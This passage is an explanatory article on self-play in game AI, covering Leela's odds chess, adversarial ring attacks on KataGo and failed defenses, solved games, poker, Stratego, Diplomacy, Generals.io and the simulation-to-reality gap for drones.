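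In the Jerusalem games it won, Leela recovered from its large deficit by keeping the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something, either because the position was too difficult or because time was short. The players who lost rarely made obvious blunders. By Lichess's accuracy measure, nobody who scored below 97% won a game, and some players lost with scores as high as 92%.

### The best move or the hardest one

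A chess program that is a queen down should lose to perfect play whatever it does, so "play the best move" gives it no guidance. To choose well, it needs some assumption about the mistakes its opponent is likely to make.

Ordinary chess engines assume an opponent about as strong as themselves. Most of Leela's odds versions assume one just strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, and they use networks trained specifically for games with missing pieces. This assumption hurts Leela's results against opponents weaker than that. If the opening goes badly, Leela often allows a draw by repetition, which weaker players gladly accept. In Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2417 against titled players, almost 100 points higher than against the whole field.

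People disagree about how far this amounts to setting traps for human opponents. Discussing Nakamura's matches, a member of the computer chess forum TalkChess wrote that Leela's odds version was tuned to play the "trickiest" move rather than the "strongest", and that this would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, disagreed. He argued that a side that is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being outnumbered 9 to 8 is better than being outnumbered 5 to 4.

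Kaufman also said that in the team's tests the odds versions did far better than any normal engine against programs trained to imitate people. Their advantage against traditional engines was probably smaller, though still clear. So the odds versions have learned some general skill at playing from behind, along with some methods that work especially well on people.

The size of the lead thus depends on what the program has been prepared to do. Leela's results show how much material a program can give away when its developers have prepared it for that task, whereas KataGo played its match largely without such preparation. A direct comparison would make the gap look larger in chess than in Go, but it would not account for this difference in preparation.

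### How far is perfect play?

Perfect play provides a fixed reference point, because no opponent can improve on the result it guarantees. Researchers know that result for a few games. A group at the University of Alberta solved checkers in 2007, proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In 2015 another group there essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. The strategy they computed isn't quite perfect, but a person could play against it for a lifetime without reliably telling it apart from perfect play.

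A perfect player doesn't necessarily have the largest possible lead over people. A checkers program that chose randomly among the moves that preserve a draw would never lose, but it might draw many games that a trickier program would win.

The newest results in Go concern very small boards. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) defines the value of a board as the number of points by which Black wins when both sides play perfectly. Establishing this value usually takes two proofs. On a 4-by-7 board, Kharma and Schintke's program, Sanko, proved that Black still wins if White receives 11.5 extra points but that White wins with 12.5, so the value is 12.

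An earlier program, using a simpler rule about repeated positions, had found that Black could take the whole 4-by-7 board, for a value of 28. Sanko used positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Most computer Go uses this rule, but it makes solving much harder because a move's legality depends on all the earlier positions in the game. A proof for one position may therefore fail if the players reached it by different moves.

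Kharma and Schintke found a quick test for when a proof can safely be reused. Subject to a few further conditions, a proof remains valid unless the winner would need to create a position that has already occurred. Reusing proofs this way reduced the work by a factor of about 6,000. Sanko solved the 5-by-5 board in 16 minutes, compared with 5.25 hours for the previous best program, and found the first values under this rule for 23 other boards. The largest of these has 30 points, compared with 361 on a full-size board.

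Estimates for full-size Go are only informed guesses. Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, and probably within seven or eight points. His main reason is that KataGo can barely gain any advantage against itself or other top programs. This is weak evidence, because programs that share a weakness would also play close games. Millions of games of self-play had not removed the weakness that the American amateur exploited.

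Chess has a similar problem. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, but the game starts with 32. Many correspondence games end in draws, but those draws don't show how often a perfect opponent would beat today's engines.

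## Does winning show that the machine knows more than people do?

Nobody can test a Go program against a perfect player, but researchers can train an opponent to beat one particular program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it plays so badly that a human novice can beat it. It wins by provoking a mistake that people easily avoid, so KataGo lacked something that ordinary players know. But professionals have also studied with Go programs and seem to have learned things from them that nobody knew before.

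### An opponent trained for one purpose

In self-play, both sides improve together. Wang and colleagues instead froze KataGo, so that it played without learning, and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. They trained the adversary only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary also used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program trained by self-play looks ahead as if its opponent would choose the same moves it would. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't need to see its internal values.

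A network that starts with random values loses nearly every game to KataGo and learns slowly from these losses. The adversary therefore started by playing early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the strongest version, the researchers increased the number of simulations in KataGo's search.

The first adversary tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early, while the adversary was ahead under the literal scoring rules of computer Go. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure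 modes*, one of the researchers recalls that they considered canceling this run and let it continue only because they had idle hardware. The new adversary began to win a few days later.

Training it took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. These are its results against KataGo without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
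| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo surpasses the best human players at around 128 simulations per move. At 10 million simulations, one move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures an opponent's group of stones by filling its last liberty. A liberty is an empty point next to one of the group's stones.

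Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary plays White and KataGo plays Black. White opens poorly, and before the tenth move KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20, White starts to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. Any player would consider these stones dead. KataGo surrounds the square, and its surrounding stones eventually form a large ring. From move 74 onward, White slowly encloses the ring, trapping it between White's stones inside and outside it.

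KataGo has more than 100 moves in which to save the ring. As late as move 189, it could still do so with a simple move that a person who had played for a few months might find. It plays elsewhere and loses the ring, which loses it the game. In most such games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before.

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, another LessWrong post. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each step of its calculation combines information only from nearby points on the board. To count a group's liberties, such a network can pass a running total from stone to stone. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the total can come back to where it started and include the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might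 then seem to have 12 after a second lap, and a group with 12 liberties would rarely need urgent defense.

Wu was over 70% confident in this account. His best evidence is that KataGo's evaluation usually becomes accurate again when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. He also estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so ordinary training does little to teach the network a more complicated way of counting.

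### Can people use the trick?

Without further training, the adversary also played two other programs, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Wu tested ring positions on both programs by hand and found that they misjudged them as badly as KataGo did, so the low win rates don't show that the weakness was mostly KataGo's own. An experienced player commenting on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* explained that the adversary had memorized how KataGo responds while the trap is being built. Another program may misjudge the trap just as badly but avoid it by chance because it plays different moves.

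People adapted the plan more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur and one of the researchers, beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games. He learned the method from the adversary's game records and played without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program head starts of three, five and nine stones, whereas Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary play. *Human games*, a collection of the researchers' game records, also lists a win against Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations a move and six wins in nine games at 4,096. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, ring attacks also work against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

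Readers of *Go has been un-solved* disagreed about how much credit people deserve for this. One objected that a computer had found the plan, at great expense. Another compared it to preparing a chess opening with an engine and then having to apply the idea alone at the board.

People contributed one skill they hadn't learned from the computer, which was recognizing that a surrounded ring was in danger. They didn't know that KataGo failed to detect this danger, although players had been studying with the program since 2019.

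### Attempts to repair the weakness

More search helps KataGo, but does not always let it find a winning move. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million simulations a move, each at the last point where it could still have won. They gave it 1 billion simulations, and it chose a losing move in all five.

KataGo's developers instead changed its training. Since December 2022, they have started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that already contain a ring or the beginnings of one. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, writing as lightvector, warned that an early retrained network had improved mainly in positions close to the final capture, so an attacker could still win by making the ring's loss inevitable much earlier. When Wang and colleagues trained their adversary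 further, it won 47% of 400 games against a retrained network that used 4,096 simulations a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new attackers against each defended program, because a defense that stops only known attacks gives little protection.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
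|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Long ring | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back at once, but the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would recreate an earlier board position. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the superko rule applies. The rule affects the best move so rarely that the network seems to have learned to ignore it.

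For the nine-round defense, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker still found another kind of ring, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. People see only slight differences between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend against.

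The remaining defense replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which every point can exchange information directly with every other. If Wu's account of miscounted liberties were the whole explanation, this should have helped a lot. The new program, which *Adversarial policies in Go* rates as just short of superhuman, still lost to ring attacks. This result doesn't rule out the other half of Wu's account, that rings are too rare in training.

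The network's design seems to matter somewhat. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players and tested them against the original adversary in 720 games, starting from positions with a ring. The adversary beat the purely convolutional network in 70% of its games, but beat a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers in only 24%. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, so its advantage might not last. The convolutional network had learned from human games, where large rings are also rare, and still had the weakness, so self-play can't be the only cause.

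The newest KataGo network in any of these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that one built on transformers was released later. None of these announcements includes results against an attacker, and the site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu says that Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things. The 2025 and 2026 versions are probably vulnerable to a newly trained attacker, but this is an inference from the failure of earlier defenses.

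### A missing concept or an unfamiliar position?

One interpretation of these defeats is that KataGo never learned a general concept of a living group, only a shortcut that gives the right answer for nearly all the groups that come up in play. A person who understands why groups live or die can apply the same reasoning to a group that forms a ring. On this view, KataGo's success in ordinary games made its understanding look more general than it was.

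The other interpretation is that KataGo is superhuman in the kinds of positions that good play produces and untrained elsewhere. Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board* support this. Fights between large groups vary enormously, and even professionals who have studied them all their lives find many difficult. Self-play covers the ordinary kinds fairly well but rarely reaches the ones with rings.

If KataGo only lacked practice, retraining it on some rings should soon have taught it to handle the others, whereas if it lacked the concept, it would have to learn each variety separately. The results lie in between but closer to the second prediction. Retraining made new attacks harder and more computationally demanding, so some of what KataGo learned carried over. But a slightly different ring still worked after nine rounds, while people who understand one of these rings can usually handle the rest.

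Besides rings, Go programs have missed other things that people knew. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a classical Go problem that modern programs consistently got wrong, although human analysts had published an excellent study of it. KataGo's developers then trained the program on that problem alone for a week, using 28 graphics processors. Like ELF OpenGo with its ladders, KataGo had surpassed human play without learning everything that people had learned about the game.

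### Average-case and worst-case superiority

A program's average-case performance is its expected result against a typical mix of opponents. Its worst-case performance is its result against the opponent who does best against it. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against 9,999 players and 3% against one other, who knows a trick. Its average across all 10,000 players is 99.89%, which almost completely hides the weakness. If everyone learned the trick, the average would fall to 3% without any change to the program.

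Exploitability puts a number on the worst case in a zero-sum game:

exploitability = score of the best possible opponent − score under perfect play by both sides

If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and each side plays Black half the time, perfect play by both sides gives each an average score of 0.5, by symmetry. A player's exploitability is how far above 0.5 the best possible opponent would score against it. An adversary scores 0.973 against KataGo at 4,096 simulations, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5. The true figure could be higher, because a better adversary might exist.

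The adversary is an extreme example of a player that a single Elo rating can't describe. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to novices. Wang and colleagues let the public play it online for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

Nobody has measured the human worst case in the same way, because a champion can't be stopped from learning while an opponent trains against them for millions of games. Such an opponent might well find a weakness. But a professional who had lost one ring of stones would watch for the next, whereas KataGo, whose network stays fixed during play, kept losing to the same plan.

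*Go has been un-solved* went further, and its author decided to change the title to state that there are probably no superhuman Go programs yet. That is right if "superhuman" means that no person can beat the program. But KataGo is still superhuman against people who play ordinary Go, as everyone did until 2022.

### What people have learned from the programs

Professionals would have gained little from studying the programs if the programs had only rediscovered what people already knew. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) note that earlier research links exposure to game programs with better and more original moves, but also with players settling on fewer patterns.

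*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the largest of these studies, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It judged each move by using a strong Go program to compare the player's winning chances after that move with the chances after the program's own choice. Professionals' moves improved markedly once superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from previously recorded games more often, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good play.

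Part of that improvement could be memorization, because a player who copies a program's opening will score well when a similar program grades the moves. But memorized moves can still be good, and programs that play them beat everybody in ordinary games. The timing of the improvement fits the idea that people learned from machines, although the study has no comparison group of professionals who never used them.

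Cerioli and colleagues measured the number of unresolved fights that affect one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each of 12 periods. For every position, they had KataGo predict who would own each part of the board at the end of the game. They then added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how the predictions changed, and repeated this many times. They assigned a strong link to two groups if the predictions for them tended to change together.

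Cerioli and colleagues summarize all the links in a position with one number, λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. It is higher when many parts of the board depend on one another. For example, λ₁ is 0.5 for two groups joined by a link of strength 0.5, and 1 for three groups with a link of that strength between every pair. They add up the average values of λ₁ over the first 200 moves and call the total the tension load.

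The tension load of professional games was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise in 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. A straight line fitted to the 12 periods accounts for about 64% of the variation (p = 0.002). Professional games since 2016 are closer in tension to Leela Zero's games than earlier ones were, though Leela Zero's still score slightly higher.

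Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from programs to leave more fights open at once. They reject general improvement as an explanation because, among players ranked from near-beginner to top amateur, tension falls as skill rises. But a pattern among amateurs need not hold among professionals. The timing is a bigger problem, because tension was already rising eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when the best programs were still weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues point to the arrival of earlier search programs, such as Crazy Stone, but professionals had much less to learn from those. Their explanation fits the peak after 2016 better than it fits the start of the rise.

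Higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play. Professionals' error rates still climb in the later middlegame as fights accumulate, while tournament programs' error rates stay low. The study shows that professional style moved closer to that of the programs, but it can't establish that the programs caused the change.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn chess concepts from AlphaZero. They searched its network for concepts, defined as directions in its internal activity that correspond to particular choices of plan. They kept a concept only if positions that illustrated it could teach another network to choose similar moves, and if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions.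 All four did better when they tried new positions of the same kinds.

Four players are too few to rule out simpler explanations, such as practice with the format or an easier second set of positions. The result is still the most direct evidence that a game program contained knowledge that people had not found in centuries of playing chess, and that they could learn some of it. Winning games could not have shown this, because a program might win by calculating further and making fewer mistakes.

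What people learn from a program becomes part of human knowledge. Shin Jinseo beat KataGo in 2026 partly by using opening moves he had memorized while studying with it. A program that had surpassed everything people knew about Go in 2017 would be measured against more knowledge today, some of it learned from similar programs.

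## Which features of a game does self-play depend on?

Go suits self-play unusually well. Its rules are exact, a simulator can easily play millions of games, and every game ends with an undisputed result. The two players have opposite interests, and both see the whole board. Many other games lack at least one of these features, and experiments on them show how self-play works less well without it.

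### What two opposed sides guarantee

Let u(x, y) be the first player's average gain when that player uses strategy x and the opponent uses strategy y. In a zero-sum game, the opponent loses the same amount. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game,

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against every opponent. The right side is the lowest average the second player can hold the first to. The equality of the two is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game. If the players alternate sides, v is zero, so a player with a minimax strategy doesn't lose on average, even to an opponent who knows the strategy in advance. When both players use such strategies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

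In this notation, a strategy's exploitability is v − min_y u(x, y). In rock-paper-scissors, with a win counted as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, choosing each move a third of the time guarantees an average of 0. If a player instead chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, gaining 0.1 a round. Always playing rock would gain the opponent nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

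In the same game, a self-play program that always learns to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the program never gets better, and an opponent who knows the current version can win every round. The average of all the versions, however, improves. After 100 versions, it is 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors, with an exploitability of 0.01.

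Plain averaging works here because each of the three moves comes up equally often in the cycle. Poker programs use a more general method, counterfactual regret minimization, which keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have scored 1 point more and scissors 2 points more, so in the next round the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the average of the strategies played this way approaches a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

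In large games, training only approximates the equilibrium, and the remaining gap can be wide. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained without any human games on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. Top players of that version could practice against DORA without limit, but it still scored 78% against them over 26 games, after a correction for luck. The researchers then stopped DORA's training and trained an opponent specifically to beat it, which won about 90% of the time. An opponent trained with a simpler method won only 77%, so testing a program against a weak opponent can make it look much harder to beat than it is.

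### When players can't see everything

A Go program can judge a move by the position it leads to. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on how often the player makes it. Bluffing works only if the player sometimes has a good hand, but if the player bets only with good hands, opponents know to fold.

Because of this, the kind of tree search that works in Go does not work here. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will choose each move a third of the time. Every move then has an expected value of zero, so the program might as well play rock every time, but a real opponent would notice and switch to paper.

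Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, dealt with this problem in three ways (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). Before the match, it used self-play to solve a simplified game that treats similar hands and similar bets as identical. During a hand, it solved the remaining part in more detail, while checking that the new strategy would not create a weakness the opponent could exploit elsewhere in the game. Overnight, it worked out responses to the unfamiliar bet sizes that its opponents had used most.

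In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, all specialists in this form of poker. It beat each of them, with an overall margin of 14.7 big blinds (the big blind is a forced bet that starts the betting) per 100 hands. The professionals' search for weaknesses partly worked against them, because Libratus used it to identify where its strategy needed more detail.

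The methods behind Libratus require too much computation when much more information is hidden. A player's two cards in Texas hold'em can form only 1,326 combinations. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, the pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, present Ataraxos, which learned Stratego entirely through self-play.

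When a game has hidden information, training can go in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Sokota and colleagues therefore penalized Ataraxos for moving too far from random play and limited how much each update could change it. They began with a strong penalty and large updates, then gradually reduced both. If they reduced the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first but soon became predictable and stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit.

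Another network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples arrangements that fit the game so far and plays out its possible moves against them, up to 40 moves ahead. It then raises the probabilities of the more successful moves and samples one. This search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the network's usual play, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search exploited quirks in its own network that other opponents don't share.

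Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for a weakness, and earned more for each win or draw. These conditions made the match a serious test, although one person can't search for weaknesses as thoroughly as the adversary that beat KataGo.

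An earlier program, DeepMind's DeepNash, shows why the choice of opponents matters. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had already left the site. At the 2023 world championship, it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost at least $3 million to train, compared with less than $8,000 for Ataraxos.

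### A fast simulator and an end within reach

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called a general. Fog hides everything except a player's own cells and those next to them. Two attempts to master it show how much results depend on the simulator's speed.

*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes the first attempt, in which the simulator ran about 3,500 steps a second. This was too slow for the program to learn from wins and losses alone, so it started by imitating 16,320 human games. Straka then gave it extra reward for gaining land, armies and castles, and had it play against three earlier versions of itself to discourage cycles. The program reached the top 25 on the public ranking.

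The second attempt, described by Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulator that reached 42.8 million steps a second on a single graphics processor. The new program trained for seven days on four of these processors, without human games, extra rewards or earlier opponents, and beat its predecessor 22–1.

The extra rewards partly made up for too little practice. In a smaller experiment, programs that received them were 150 Elo points ahead after 24 hours of training but only 90 ahead after 48 hours.

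Even with a fast simulator, an untrained program has to reach the end of a game to learn from it. On a full-size board, a program that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general, so it rarely receives a reward. Straka and colleagues began with the generals two to six cells apart and moved them farther apart as the program improved. They also stopped any game that reached 2,048 turns and gave both sides a reward of zero.

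A form of averaging still helped. The program that played in public used a running average of the network's adjustable values over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Near the end of training, this average was 32 Elo points stronger than the latest version. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retained ways of dealing with opponents that the latest version no longer met.

The program led the public ranking in all ten weekly tables during a two-month trial. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and another top player, shimatetsu, by 32 to 18. The chance that some other player was at least as good is 25% under one version of Elo and 0.3% under another. Other people have since built on the published code, and Straka reports that the program has fallen to second place.

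Mithraaaa won about a quarter of the games against the Generals.io program, whereas no professional wins a quarter of even games against a top Go program by playing normally. When players must guess what they can't see, even a perfect player will sometimes guess wrong, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the Generals.io program is further from perfect play.

### More than two sides

The minimax guarantee doesn't extend to games with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. If the ring is a clock face and there are three players, 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so is 2, 6 and 10. But if two players choose 12 and 8 from the first equilibrium and the third chooses 6 from the second, two of them end up only two hours apart, even though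 each has played an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, this can't happen, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

Self-play can still succeed without the guarantee. Brown and Sandholm's 2019 program Pluribus learned six-player poker by playing against copies of itself for eight days on one server, at a cost of about $144. In 10,000 hands against changing groups of five professionals, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error was 2.5, so the evidence that Pluribus was better than the professionals is good but much weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

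Diplomacy players almost have to cooperate, while poker players have little reason to. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, and the support order has to match the attack exactly. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to work out each other's intentions from the moves.

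Diplomacy also lacks a single agreed result, because games often end in a draw and players score draws in different ways. Suppose four players survive with 10, 8, 8 and 8 centers. One system gives each of them 25% of the points. Another divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's center count, which gives the leader 100/292, or about 34%. The second system rewards taking an extra center even when nobody can win, so a program trained under one system may play badly under the other.

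Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on the seven-player game. They compared programs by putting one copy of a program among six copies of another, so equal players would each score about 14.3%. One of the other programs, SearchBot, had learned from human games.

| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
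| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA played very well among copies of itself but below average among programs that played more like people. It even did badly among copies of an agent from a second training run that used the same method but started from different random values. This is probably because each run developed its own conventions about which unit attacks, which one supports and where, so a player who doesn't know them sends support to the wrong place.

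### Learning to play with people

Starting from human games doesn't fully solve this problem, because self-play gradually pulls a program away from human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore added a penalty that applies throughout training. Their program, Diplodocus, tries to maximize

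expected score − λ × D(π‖τ)

Here π is the program's policy, and τ is a policy that imitates people. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the expected score Q(a) of each action a stays fixed, the best policy chooses a with probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

For example, suppose people choose action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, and the expected scores are 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. With λ = 0.1, the program still chooses A about 60% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it almost always chooses B. Diplodocus models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, but uses a low λ for its own moves, so it can predict what people will do without copying their mistakes.

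Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew a program was present but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, one version of Diplodocus ranked first, with an average score of 27%. The best-ranked person averaged 25%, and DORA came 32nd with 13%. The researchers say the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much clearer.

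Whether an AI is superhuman at Diplomacy depends on who the other players are. DORA would easily beat a person playing against six copies of it, but it was an ordinary player when the others were people. Diplodocus did better against people because its training kept its play close to what they expect.

Hanabi is a card game with no opponents. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other limited hints, and share a score of up to 25. A program using the method behind Ataraxos averaged 24.65 in the two-player game and got a perfect score in 78% of games, but its partner was always another copy of itself. Two copies might learn that a hint about red means "discard your oldest card," which would confuse a person. Bakhtin and colleagues note that earlier studies found that programs trained by simple self-play performed poorly in Hanabi with people or human-like partners. A nearly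 perfect score with a copy is therefore not evidence of superhuman teamwork.

### When the machine has better access to the game

Dexterity and eyesight hardly matter in Go. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, players act continuously, so a player with faster reactions and a better view can win without better strategy.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, learned first from human games and then by playing against a large pool of its own versions, some of which specialized in finding weaknesses. In matches that DeepMind released in January 2019, it beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0. AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map at once, while Komincz had to move a camera around. He then won an exhibition game against a version that also had to use a camera. That version had trained for less time, so one game can't show how much the wider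 view had helped. Later in 2019, with a camera and a limit on how fast it could act, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, which is not superhuman by the standard of the best individual player.

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, received exact information about the game directly from the software instead of reading it from a screen. Its training combined self-play with hand-designed rewards. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0, but only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters were available, so the match didn't show whether it could beat them at the full game.

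Brown and Sandholm add that people learned to beat both programs with more experience against them. Dota 2 has ten players, but teammates share a goal and can share information, so in theory it counts as a two-player zero-sum game, like StarCraft II. Each game therefore has an unbeatable strategy, but Brown and Sandholm suggest that neither program's training method was certain to find it.

Access could also matter in Generals.io, where a turn lasts half a second. The program plays under the same fog of war as human players and can make only one move a turn, but it never gets tired or misses a turn. Its results don't separate this advantage from better strategy.

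| Feature | Where it is missing or weak | What its loss costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Most physical tasks | Practice may not match the real task |
| Fast, cheap simulator | The first Generals.io attempt | The program needs human games and hand-designed rewards |
| An end that beginners can reach | Generals.io on a full-size board | The program gets almost no reward until someone makes the task easier |
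| Undisputed result | Draws in Diplomacy | The best strategy depends on the scoring system |
| Full information | Poker, Stratego, Generals.io | Ordinary tree search fails, and the program must stay unpredictable |
| Only two sides | Six-player poker | The minimax guarantee disappears, though self-play can still work |
| No need to cooperate | Seven-player Diplomacy, Hanabi | Skill with copies may not carry over to people |
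| Equal access to the game | StarCraft II, Dota 2 | A win may reflect speed or a better view instead of strategy |

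## Does the method work in the physical world?

A drone race has a clear win condition, because the first drone to finish the course wins. But nobody can write down exact rules for how air flows around a drone in a sharp turn, so a simulator can only approximate the airflow. Because of this mismatch, which engineers call the reality gap, a policy that wins in the simulator may crash on the real course.

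Practicing only on real machines would avoid the gap between simulation and reality but take far too long. AlphaGo Zero played itself 4.9 million times in three days. Flying a 17-second race that many times would take more than two and a half years, even with no stops for batteries or repairs.

### Two ways to narrow the gap

Suppose a drone flying at 20 meters per second has to stop before it reaches a wall. In the simulator, braking takes 20 meters per second off its speed every second, so its stopping distance is

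v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 20) = 10 meters

A policy trained only in this simulator learns to brake 10 meters from the wall. If the real drone slows by only 18 meters per second each second, it needs 11.1 meters to stop, so it hits the wall at about 23 km/h.

Domain randomization varies the simulator's physics from one practice run to the next. If the braking varies by 30% in either direction, the weakest value is 14 m/s², and a policy that must always stop in time has to start braking 14.3 meters from the wall. That policy would work on the real drone, but it would brake three meters earlier than necessary and lose time in a race.

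The alternative is to measure the real machine and correct the simulator:

real motion = simulated motion + correction

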